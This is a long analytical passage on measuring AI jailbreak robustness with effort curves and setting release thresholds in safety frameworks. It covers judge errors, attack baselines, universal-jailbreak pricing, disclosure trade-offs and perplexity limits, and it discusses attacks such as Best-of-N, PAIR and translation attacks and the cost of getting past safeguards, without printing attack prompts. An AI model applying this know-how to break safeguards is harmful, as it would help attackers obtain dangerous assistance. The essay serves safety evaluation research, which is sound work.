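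Automated judges seem to be a long way from that. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful answers in one set and 5.8% in the other. The first set contains no outright refusals, which are easy to judge, so the error rate in an ordinary test should be lower. Errors also tend to cluster on certain requests, so they accumulate more slowly. But even a tenth of the measured error rates would be about 0.5%.

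Attacks that make many attempts benefit most when an automated judge wrongly flags answers as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before correction for these errors and the lowest after it.

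The correction multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. This works if testers stop at the first flagged answer to each request. If they collect several, as the paper recommends, the correction lowers the ASR too much, because any one of those answers might be a real success.

Its main finding, that judges do little better than chance, describes hard cases, because people labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. For the same reason, the finding can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

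Missing real successes distorts a curve less than counting failures as successes. If a judge misses a quarter of successes at random, an attack that rarely works will appear to need about a third more attempts to reach any given success rate. That error is modest and stays proportionally the same along the curve, whereas false successes can eventually push a safe model's curve close to 100%.

Testers can fix this by checking the first apparent success on every request by hand. With 200 requests and 100 attempts at each, a test produces 20,000 answers but at most 200 first successes. If a first success turns out to be false, the testers check the next flagged answer, resuming the attack if it had stopped. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of answers, they would have to read only about 100 answers from a perfectly safe model.

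*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes an automated alternative, which is to run the judge on the same attack several times and count a success only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes errors that vary between calls, but not errors the judge makes every time. A panel of different judges has a similar weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

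Testers should also send the unmodified requests as many times as they try the attack. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 50 requests, sending each one 100 times to Llama 2 7B.

| How they decided whether an answer was harmful | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| It contained no standard refusal phrase | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model with written scoring rules | 50% |
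| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

Without this baseline, a jailbreak that reached 50% after 100 attempts might look effective even if it did no better than repetition alone. Most of the apparent failures in the table's first row were false, while many in the third row were probably real.

The baseline can't replace checking by hand, because some attacks produce answers that are especially likely to fool a judge. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by the search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by the language model. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

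This objection is fatal to an unchecked curve at a large budget. But a single attack success rate after 100 attempts has the same problem, and testers with a curve at least have a list of first successes to check.

### Cost, choice of axis and crossing curves

A tester who reports ASR@100 has usually already run the attempts needed to draw the curve up to 100. Drawing it requires only a record of when each success came. The curve takes more computation if the tester would otherwise have stopped sooner, or if the best settings for the attack change with the budget. Beyer and colleagues point out that GCG's default settings already require 256,000 passes through the model for each request, which is a lot of computation even for one figure. They also accept that small tests let researchers with little money try out ideas quickly. Those researchers can still publish a short curve.

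The choice of axis is a more serious problem, because a developer can pick whichever unit makes its model look hardest to break. Measuring effort in compute, for example, makes large models look harder to break. Testers could choose the axis's unit and scale before the test, when they set their attempt budgets, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend doing for the budgets. If they also publish the effort spent on each request in several units, readers can redraw the curve in any of them.

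When two curves cross, readers may want one figure to settle which model is safer. Each of the usual summary figures leaves something out.

| Summary figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Success rate at a fixed budget | Results at every other budget |
| Cost to reach a fixed success rate | How often cheaper attacks work |
| Area under the curve | Whether successes came early or late |
| Average rise for each tenfold increase in budget | How high the curve started |

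Ehghaghi and colleagues set the cost of reaching a success rate to infinity if the attack never reaches it. With a target of 50%, a model on which the attack succeeded for 49% of requests and a model on which it never succeeded would both have an infinite cost. Reporting the largest budget tested and the success rate at that budget is more accurate.

The area under a curve depends on the scale of the spending axis. Suppose the failure rate of the hypothetical Model B rises evenly with every tenfold increase in spending, from 1% of requests at $10 to 60% at $10,000. The curve's average height is about 31% on a logarithmic scale and 52% on a linear one. A model that failed on 40% of requests at every budget in that range would look less safe than Model B on the logarithmic scale but safer on the linear one.

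If two curves really cross, their ranking depends on how much attackers will spend, and no summary figure can change that. Readers need to know about the crossing, and those with a particular attacker in mind can compare the curves at that attacker's budget. Nguyen and colleagues also call for curves of success against budget and warn that combining everything into one indicator can hide what each part contributes.

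A different criticism is that one curve per attack is too few. Most attacks have settings, such as the style of the prompt, and researchers often report only the best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two extra figures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best setting is above the average:

(best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

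Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded. The tests covered nine versions of PAIR on 100 requests, combining three prompt styles with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. Against Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on 39.7%, which gives a sensitivity of 0.425. Together, the three styles at three rounds succeeded on 88%. Another attack teaches the model a code and then makes the request in that code. On the same model, the best of its 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests, and all 36 together succeeded on 100%.

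Both measures partly reflect effort. An attacker who uses 36 settings makes at least 36 attempts, so comparing 100% with 81% again compares different numbers of attempts. A fair comparison would be with the best setting tried 36 times, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal didn't test. Their PAIR results on Mistral-7B suggest that varying the style isn't always the best use of attempts. Trying all three styles for one round each succeeded on 48% of requests, while three rounds with a single style succeeded on between 53% and 69%.

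Most of the sensitivity comes from varying the number of rounds. Among the versions with three rounds, the average rises to 59% and the sensitivity falls from 0.425 to about 0.14. Adding settings that rarely work also raises the sensitivity, though an experienced attacker would skip them.

The proposal is still useful if testers apply it separately at each budget, plotting a band from the worst setting's result to the best. This need not add much work, because Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask researchers to report only the settings they ran, and many researchers already run several to choose the best.

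### Could the results help attackers?

Attackers can use a published curve to see which model is cheapest to break and roughly how much money they would need. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) suggest asking whether a publication merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They are especially cautious about models that anyone can download, which developers can't patch after release.

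Their benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests eight such models. MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each model and the difference between its results with and without attacks. It publishes results for each type of harm only for all the models combined. The prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks stay private, though authorised reviewers can inspect them. Secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the prompts, which could improve scores without making the models much safer.

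For weapons that could kill many people, Maple, Yucel and colleagues expect only ever to publish combined results like these. For other harms, they intend to publish results for each model once they can give margins of error. FAR.AI's leaderboard is much more open and lists a separate price for each model, in areas that include chemical weapons.

Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping their results secret would have been more dangerous than publishing them, because people would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. This is a good argument for publishing that a defence fails and how often, but a weaker one for publishing working attacks, which trusted reviewers could check in private.

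Someone who learns that a model costs $58 to jailbreak still has to find a jailbreak, unless the report includes one. The objection that publishing helps attackers is therefore strong against releasing prompts or full records of successful attacks, but fairly weak against releasing success rates and costs. A developer that hosts its model can also fix the weakness before the testers publish anything. The hardest case is a downloadable model that is cheap to jailbreak and could help with a weapon of mass destruction. Even knowing which model to choose might help an attacker, so reporting results combined across models is a sensible compromise.

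### When one number is enough

Testers need only one confirmed harmful answer to prove that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their conditions because it doesn't measure a rate.

A single success rate is sometimes enough. If a provider reliably blocks users after ten attempts and new accounts are hard to get, the budget is effectively fixed, and ASR@10 is the figure the provider mainly needs. A developer that runs the same test after every update can test at one budget and measure the whole curve if the result changes. If one model's curve is clearly lower than another's at every budget tested, the result at any of those budgets ranks the two models correctly, although it doesn't show the size of the difference across budgets.

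### What a curve report must state

Most of these items also appear in the minimum record that Nguyen and colleagues propose for jailbreak tests:

- the version of the model, its settings and safeguards, and the date of the test
- where the requests came from, how many there were and how the testers chose them
- which attacks and settings the testers tried, who ran them, and whether anyone adapted them to this model
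- the unit of effort, what it includes, the largest budget and the rule for stopping, with a note of which choices came before the test
- what counted as a success, how often the judge was wrong in each direction, and how many first successes people checked
- the curve for unmodified requests at the same budgets
- the number of requests still unbroken at the end, and the margin of error at each budget
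- how often the system refused harmless requests
- what the testers withheld, and who can inspect it.

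## How should a safety framework set a threshold on a curve?

An effort curve shows how often attacks succeed at each budget, but a developer still has to decide which curves are good enough to justify releasing a model. Safety frameworks set thresholds for this decision, and most current thresholds describe a dangerous ability in words. These descriptions often include who the attacker is, but not how much money, time or computing the attacker or the tester has.

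### What the current frameworks and laws say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The threshold therefore specifies the attacker's skill but not how much effort the attacker can put in. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices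 fit the new laws, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

Google DeepMind's policy comes closer to naming a budget. Under version 3.0, a model reached the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helped "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add "expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't specify how many dollars or hours count as low or medium. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches one of these critical levels. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels, a new kind of threshold, in certain domains.

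The last version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* before its February 2026 rewrite named people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, as the attackers to worry about. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all the models Anthropic has deployed (Anthropic, 2026). A later update clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches by doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. That threshold has no attacker or budget because it concerns the pace of research. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

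The rewrite also changed how firmly the policy binds Anthropic. In the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people.

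The laws leave the choice of threshold to developers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define risk tiers that "are measurable" and based on model capabilities, and they may add "other suitable metrics". A point on an effort curve would qualify, but the code doesn't require one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither requirement sets a limit on a test result.

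The wording quoted here gives no number of attempts, tokens, hours or dollars. METR found that seven of the 12 policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, separately promised tests that draw out a model's full capabilities. But the amount of effort put into testing can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. When AISI raised its token budget for hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about two hours to 14. Those models would have crossed an eight-hour threshold only at the larger budget.

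Microsoft argues in its policy that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while researchers are still learning how to assess these risks. That is reasonable for a new field, but qualitative thresholds can be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

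### Four forms of threshold

A developer that has measured an effort curve *S*(*b*) could set a maximum success rate at one budget. For example, it could require that attacks costing up to $1,000 per request succeed on no more than 5% of requests. It could instead set a minimum cost for reaching a given success rate, such as requiring that attacks cost more than $1,000 per request to succeed on more than 5% of requests.

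These two examples are the same rule, because an effort curve never falls, so a model at or below 5% at $1,000 can only exceed 5% at a higher budget. But the developer learns something different about its margin from each. A model at 4.9% at $1,000 might exceed 5% at $1,010 or still be below it at $1 million. A framework should require both the success rate, which shows what share of requests attackers can already break, and the cost of reaching the limit, which shows how much more they would have to spend.

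Either rule can let the wrong model through if two models' curves cross. The invented Model A fails on 5% of requests at $10 and 8% at $10,000, while the invented Model B fails on 1% at $10 and 60% at $10,000. Only Model B passes a limit of 3% at $10, and only Model A passes a limit of 10% at $10,000.

A ceiling over the whole curve avoids this by setting a limit at every budget. Testers could check it at three or four budgets, with limits such as 1% at $100, 5% at $10,000 and 25% at $1 million, and a model would have to pass at all of them. The limits can rise with the budget because fewer attackers have large budgets, but a ceiling alone doesn't determine how quickly they should rise. It also rejects a model that exceeds one limit by a single percentage point and stays well below the others, even if that model would do less harm overall than one that only just passes everywhere.

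The fourth form of threshold limits expected harm directly. It divides attackers into groups. If group *i* has *n*ᵢ attackers with budget *b*ᵢ, and each success by one of them does harm *w*ᵢ, the total is

*H* = *n*₁ × *S*(*b*₁) × *w*₁ + *n*₂ × *S*(*b*₂) × *w*₂ + …

and the developer sets a maximum for *H*. Clymer and colleagues' method of combining a curve with estimates of how long attackers persist belongs to this family.

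### Adding up harm over attackers

Suppose there are three groups of attackers, and give Models A and B new success rates:

| Number of attackers | Budget of each | Harm per success | Success rate on Model A | Success rate on Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 100 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | $1 million | 10,000 | 30% | 90% |

The expected number of successful attackers is 200 + 10 + 0.3, or about 210, on Model A. On Model B it is 10 + 20 + 0.9, or about 31. Model B looks almost seven times safer. But when we weight each success by the harm it does, the ranking reverses:

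Model A: 200 × 1 + 10 × 100 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 4,200

Model B: 10 × 1 + 20 × 100 + 0.9 × 10,000 = 11,010

The reversal holds without the attacker with $1 million, since the totals are then 1,200 for Model A and 2,010 for Model B. But it depends on how steeply harm rises with budget. If each group did ten times as much harm per success as the group below it, the totals would be 330 for Model A and 300 for Model B, so Model A would be worse. Model B becomes worse when the multiple is a little over 11.

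The total is much less certain than the ranking. The richest attacker accounts for 71% of the harm on Model A and 82% on Model B. If there were ten such attackers instead of one, Model B's total would be about 92,000. Nobody can count these people accurately, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to assume there are few.

The formula also treats the share of requests that testers broke as one attacker's chance of success. That is reasonable for an attacker with a single request like those on the test list. Someone planning a weapon may need answers to dozens of connected questions, and then has to act on them. The harm weights have to account for how often a successful attack leads to harm.

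Attackers who share techniques cause a bigger problem, because Model B's good result at low budgets would last only until someone shared a method that works at those budgets. About 20 of the attackers with $10,000 succeed on Model B, a success rate of 20%. If one of them published a method that gave everyone with $100 the same rate, the expected number of successes would rise from 31 to about 2,021.

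Attackers can also choose between models, as *AI Security Leaderboard* warns. Suppose both models are on the market and every attacker picks the easier one. Attackers with $100 choose Model A and the rest choose Model B, so the total harm is 200 + 2,000 + 9,000 = 11,200. Withdrawing Model B would cut this to 4,200, while withdrawing Model A would cut it only to 11,010. A developer that considers only its own model would miss how much of the harm attackers could cause with another model anyway.

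These uncertainties make expected harm a poor pass mark, because outsiders can't check the developer's guesses about attackers. It is more useful for deciding how high a ceiling should be at each budget. A developer could publish the attacker groups and weights it assumes, work out which curves keep total expected harm acceptable, and then write limits at three or four budgets into its framework. Outside testers could check those limits directly. Google DeepMind's phrase "expected harm" and Anthropic's Risk Reports suggest that both companies already partly think about risk this way.

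### Would ten hours of work deter anyone?

After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, commenters disagreed about what such a limit would have to be. One argued that people could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely hinder anyone serious about building a biological weapon. If building one takes a person a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours, ten hours is 0.5% of that time.

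Several replies questioned the evidence. A well-known demonstration had concerned a chemical weapon, but the protections covered only biological ones, which the team that made it acknowledged having missed. The team later spent closer to 40 person-hours finding a general method that also got past the biological filters, and reported it so that Anthropic could patch it. Another reply asked how an attacker would tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one.

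The most important reply was that searching for a jailbreak means sending many suspicious queries, which makes the attacker easier to catch. Suppose the search takes 500 queries. If each query has a 1% chance of triggering a response that stops the attacker, the attacker's chance of finishing the search is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the attacker's chance of finishing rises to 61%. The same ten hours of work could therefore be a strong obstacle or a weak one, depending on the provider's monitoring. The provider's response also matters, because an attacker can often replace a banned account but can't undo a report to the police.

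The critic is right that the working time alone would not stop a determined group. The reply about exposure holds only if the attacker searches on a hosted model with good monitoring, and even then it is weaker against someone who first practises on a downloaded model or copies a published jailbreak. A threshold for a hosted model should therefore combine a minimum number of expert hours with a minimum chance of detection during the search. For a downloadable model, the threshold can only be based on effort, and ten hours looks far too low.

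### What cost bands can and cannot do

FAR.AI sorts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak into three bands: under $500, $500 to $5,000, and above $5,000. Bands suit estimates this rough. FAR.AI's two cost estimates for breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking, $24 and $206, differ more than eightfold, but both fall in the lowest band.

Sampling error doesn't move the weaker models out of that band either. The search found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro among 1,000 combinations, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.1% to 2.8%. The average price of $278 could then be from about $177 to $439.

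But the band can depend on how the attacker searches. Gemini's price in the chemical domain falls in the lowest band for an attacker who uses the eight-request screen, and in the middle band for one who doesn't. The published limit of $14,200 puts Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the top band, but if the limit with a screen is nearer $1,100, the test shows only that they belong in the middle band or above. So a framework that uses bands has to specify the search method as well as the prices.

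Even the top band starts at $5,000, which many attackers could afford. The novice that Clymer and colleagues describe has up to $30,000, six times that amount. The bands can show that one developer's safeguards are much weaker than another's, but not that any model is safe enough to release.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards has a similarly limited aim, but it sets its limit in terms of attacks rather than money. Safeguards should be good enough that no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that setting a minimum is much simpler than defining adequate security, because developers can meet it with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly. A model that fails has safeguards below the state of the art, though passing doesn't guarantee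 that a model is secure.

This kind of standard is a good first requirement because it needs no estimate of how many attackers exist. Its weakness is that it depends on current industry practice. If every developer's safeguards were poor, a developer could meet the standard and still exceed a limit on expected harm.

### Tightening the limit as models improve

Most frameworks set requirements in tiers, so a model at the bottom of a tier needs the same safeguards as one at the top. If the second model's help is four times as likely to lead to a working weapon, and attackers get past both models' safeguards equally often, the expected harm is four times as high.

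GovAI recommends that developers specify how safeguard requirements strengthen as a model gives more help with biological weapons within one tier. The expected-harm formula shows one way to do this. Let *u* be the chance that a successful attack leads to real harm, and write the total as

*u* × (*n*₁ × *S*(*b*₁) × *w*₁ + *n*₂ × *S*(*b*₂) × *w*₂ + …)

If *u* triples, the developer can keep the total constant by cutting the permitted success rate at every budget to a third. Limits set at Model A's rates of 2%, 10% and 30% would fall to about 0.7%, 3.3% and 10%. The developer would need capability tests good enough to estimate *u*, and these estimates are much less precise than attack success rates. But even a rough rule would be better than leaving the limits unchanged until a model reaches the next tier.

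The report also recommends that developers judge safeguards separately for each major way they offer a model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, would need separate judgements. A ceiling suitable for anonymous users would be unnecessarily strict for a research institute the developer has vetted. GovAI recommends giving legitimate scientists this kind of trusted access, with extra oversight to compensate for the looser restrictions.

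GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. These levels would cover the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release, which most current tests leave out. They would fit well with a ceiling that sets a separate limit for each group of attackers. However, a deployment with strong monitoring and weak refusals could get the same level as one with weak monitoring and strong refusals. A developer could show the difference by publishing effort curves with and without bans alongside the level.

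### Margins for better attacks and falling prices

A test measures the attacks and prices of one date, but the model may stay in use for months. A developer can allow for this by testing at a larger budget than the attackers it worries about have today. If attackers may become *m* times more efficient and prices fall by a factor of *g* a year, a test meant to last *t* years needs a budget of

*b*₀ × *m* × *g*^*t*

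where *b*₀ is the attackers' present budget.

Suppose the developer is worried about attackers with $1,000 and allows for attacks that are ten times more efficient. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold each year. This suggests setting *g* to 13, although nobody has shown that the cost of jailbreaks follows the same trend.

| Time until the next test | Budget to test at |
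|---|---|
| Three months | about $19,000 |
| Six months | about $36,000 |
| One year | $130,000 |

Spending the largest budget on each of 200 requests would cost $26 million. More frequent tests are much cheaper, and testers can also extend a measured curve if they state how they did it. For universal jailbreaks, testers spend the budget on one search instead of on each request, so direct tests are easier to afford.

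The same price trend would quickly make fixed bands out of date. A jailbreak that costs $5,000 today would cost about $385 a year later, moving it from the edge of FAR.AI's top band to the bottom band. A developer could adjust the bands' edges each year, or define them in a unit that goes out of date more slowly.

The factor *m* is harder to choose. In FAR.AI's tests, the share of combinations that worked rose more than tenfold when an expert chose them, so a margin of ten for better methods is hardly extreme. But no multiple of the budget can cover every new technique, as Nasr and colleagues showed by designing attacks against existing defences.

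Anthropic has already found a margin hard to maintain. Its first policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", meant to make tests give a warning before a model grew sixfold in effective training compute and became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer and had relied on observations and rough predictions, because its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at the time but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

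### Deciding on the upper confidence limit

A rule based on the measured success rate rewards small tests, because a developer that tests only a few requests can pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 5% and the attack's true success rate is 8%. With 50 requests, there is a 23% chance that the attack succeeds on two or fewer, which gives a measured rate of at most 4%. With 500 requests, the chance of measuring 5% or less is under 1%.

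The developer can reverse that incentive by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below the limit. For a measured rate *r* on *n* requests, the Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses for its results, has the upper end

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) + *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Under a 5% limit, a model could fail on at most three of 200 requests, or 1.5%. With 1,000 requests it could fail on 36, or 3.6%. A developer confident in its safeguards would then have a reason to run a larger test. For a threshold on cost, the cautious choice is the lower end of the interval, so Gemini's average price of $278 would count as about $177.

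This caution can make a model fail only because its measurement is uncertain, especially in capability tests. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the limit were 40 hours, the model would pass on the estimate but fail on the upper end of the interval. A developer shouldn't have to treat every uncertain result as proof of danger, but it can run more tests or add safeguards until it knows more.

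The confidence interval covers only chance variation in which requests and attempts the testers used, not judge errors or attacks nobody tried. A framework therefore needs the margin for better attacks as well as the confidence limit.

### When to test again

A fixed interval is the simplest rule for retesting, but a short one can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic said it had finished one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that the extra days had improved the elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its earlier evaluations had also lacked basic methods, such as trying several answers and keeping the best. A retest that uses less effort than the original can make a more capable model look safer, so the framework should set a minimum effort for retests as well as an interval.

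Events can make a result obsolete before the next scheduled test. GovAI asks developers to report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. A developer should retest its safeguards if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on similar models, or if a stronger open model gives attackers better automated help. It should also retest after changing its filters, its monitoring or who has access. A fall in prices that uses up the margin early is also a good trigger, and the easiest to check because prices are public.

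The framework should also say what happens while the developer retests. For a hosted model, the developer could tighten its filters or limit access until the result arrives. The developer can't do this with a downloadable model, so that model needs a larger margin before release. This follows from the table of test budgets, with *t* set to the number of years the developer expects attackers to find the model useful.

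### A limit on one yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a simpler kind of threshold, which would limit how capable models may become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of

−ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

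over a piece of text the model has not seen. Lower values mean better predictions. According to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

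Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement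 learning.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. On an effort curve, loss describes the starting point, before anyone has spent effort drawing out what the model can do, so two models with the same loss can end up with very different capabilities.

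In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would put more work into everything else.

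Average loss per token is also hard to compare between companies whose models divide text differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their average losses per token are 1 and 0.77, so the second model looks closer to the limit only because its tokens are shorter. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix it.

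Deliberate manipulation is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on normal text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. They also worry that companies would save up better training methods and use them all at once when the limit ended. They still favour the proposal if a reasonable outside body enforces it, because it would slow development and developers could add further limits later.

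Perplexity is easier to measure than the success rates in effort curves, because testers don't have to attack the model or build an agent. Lorica also notes that it has stayed useful as many benchmarks became obsolete. These advantages make it a good way to decide when developers must stop and run fuller tests. But it isn't a good pass mark for release, because it contains no information about a model's safeguards and very little about what the model can do with more effort.

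A trigger based on log-perplexity would have to keep up with very fast changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier pace, crossing the window from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months. At the later pace it would take less than seven weeks, much shorter than the six months Anthropic once allowed between evaluations.
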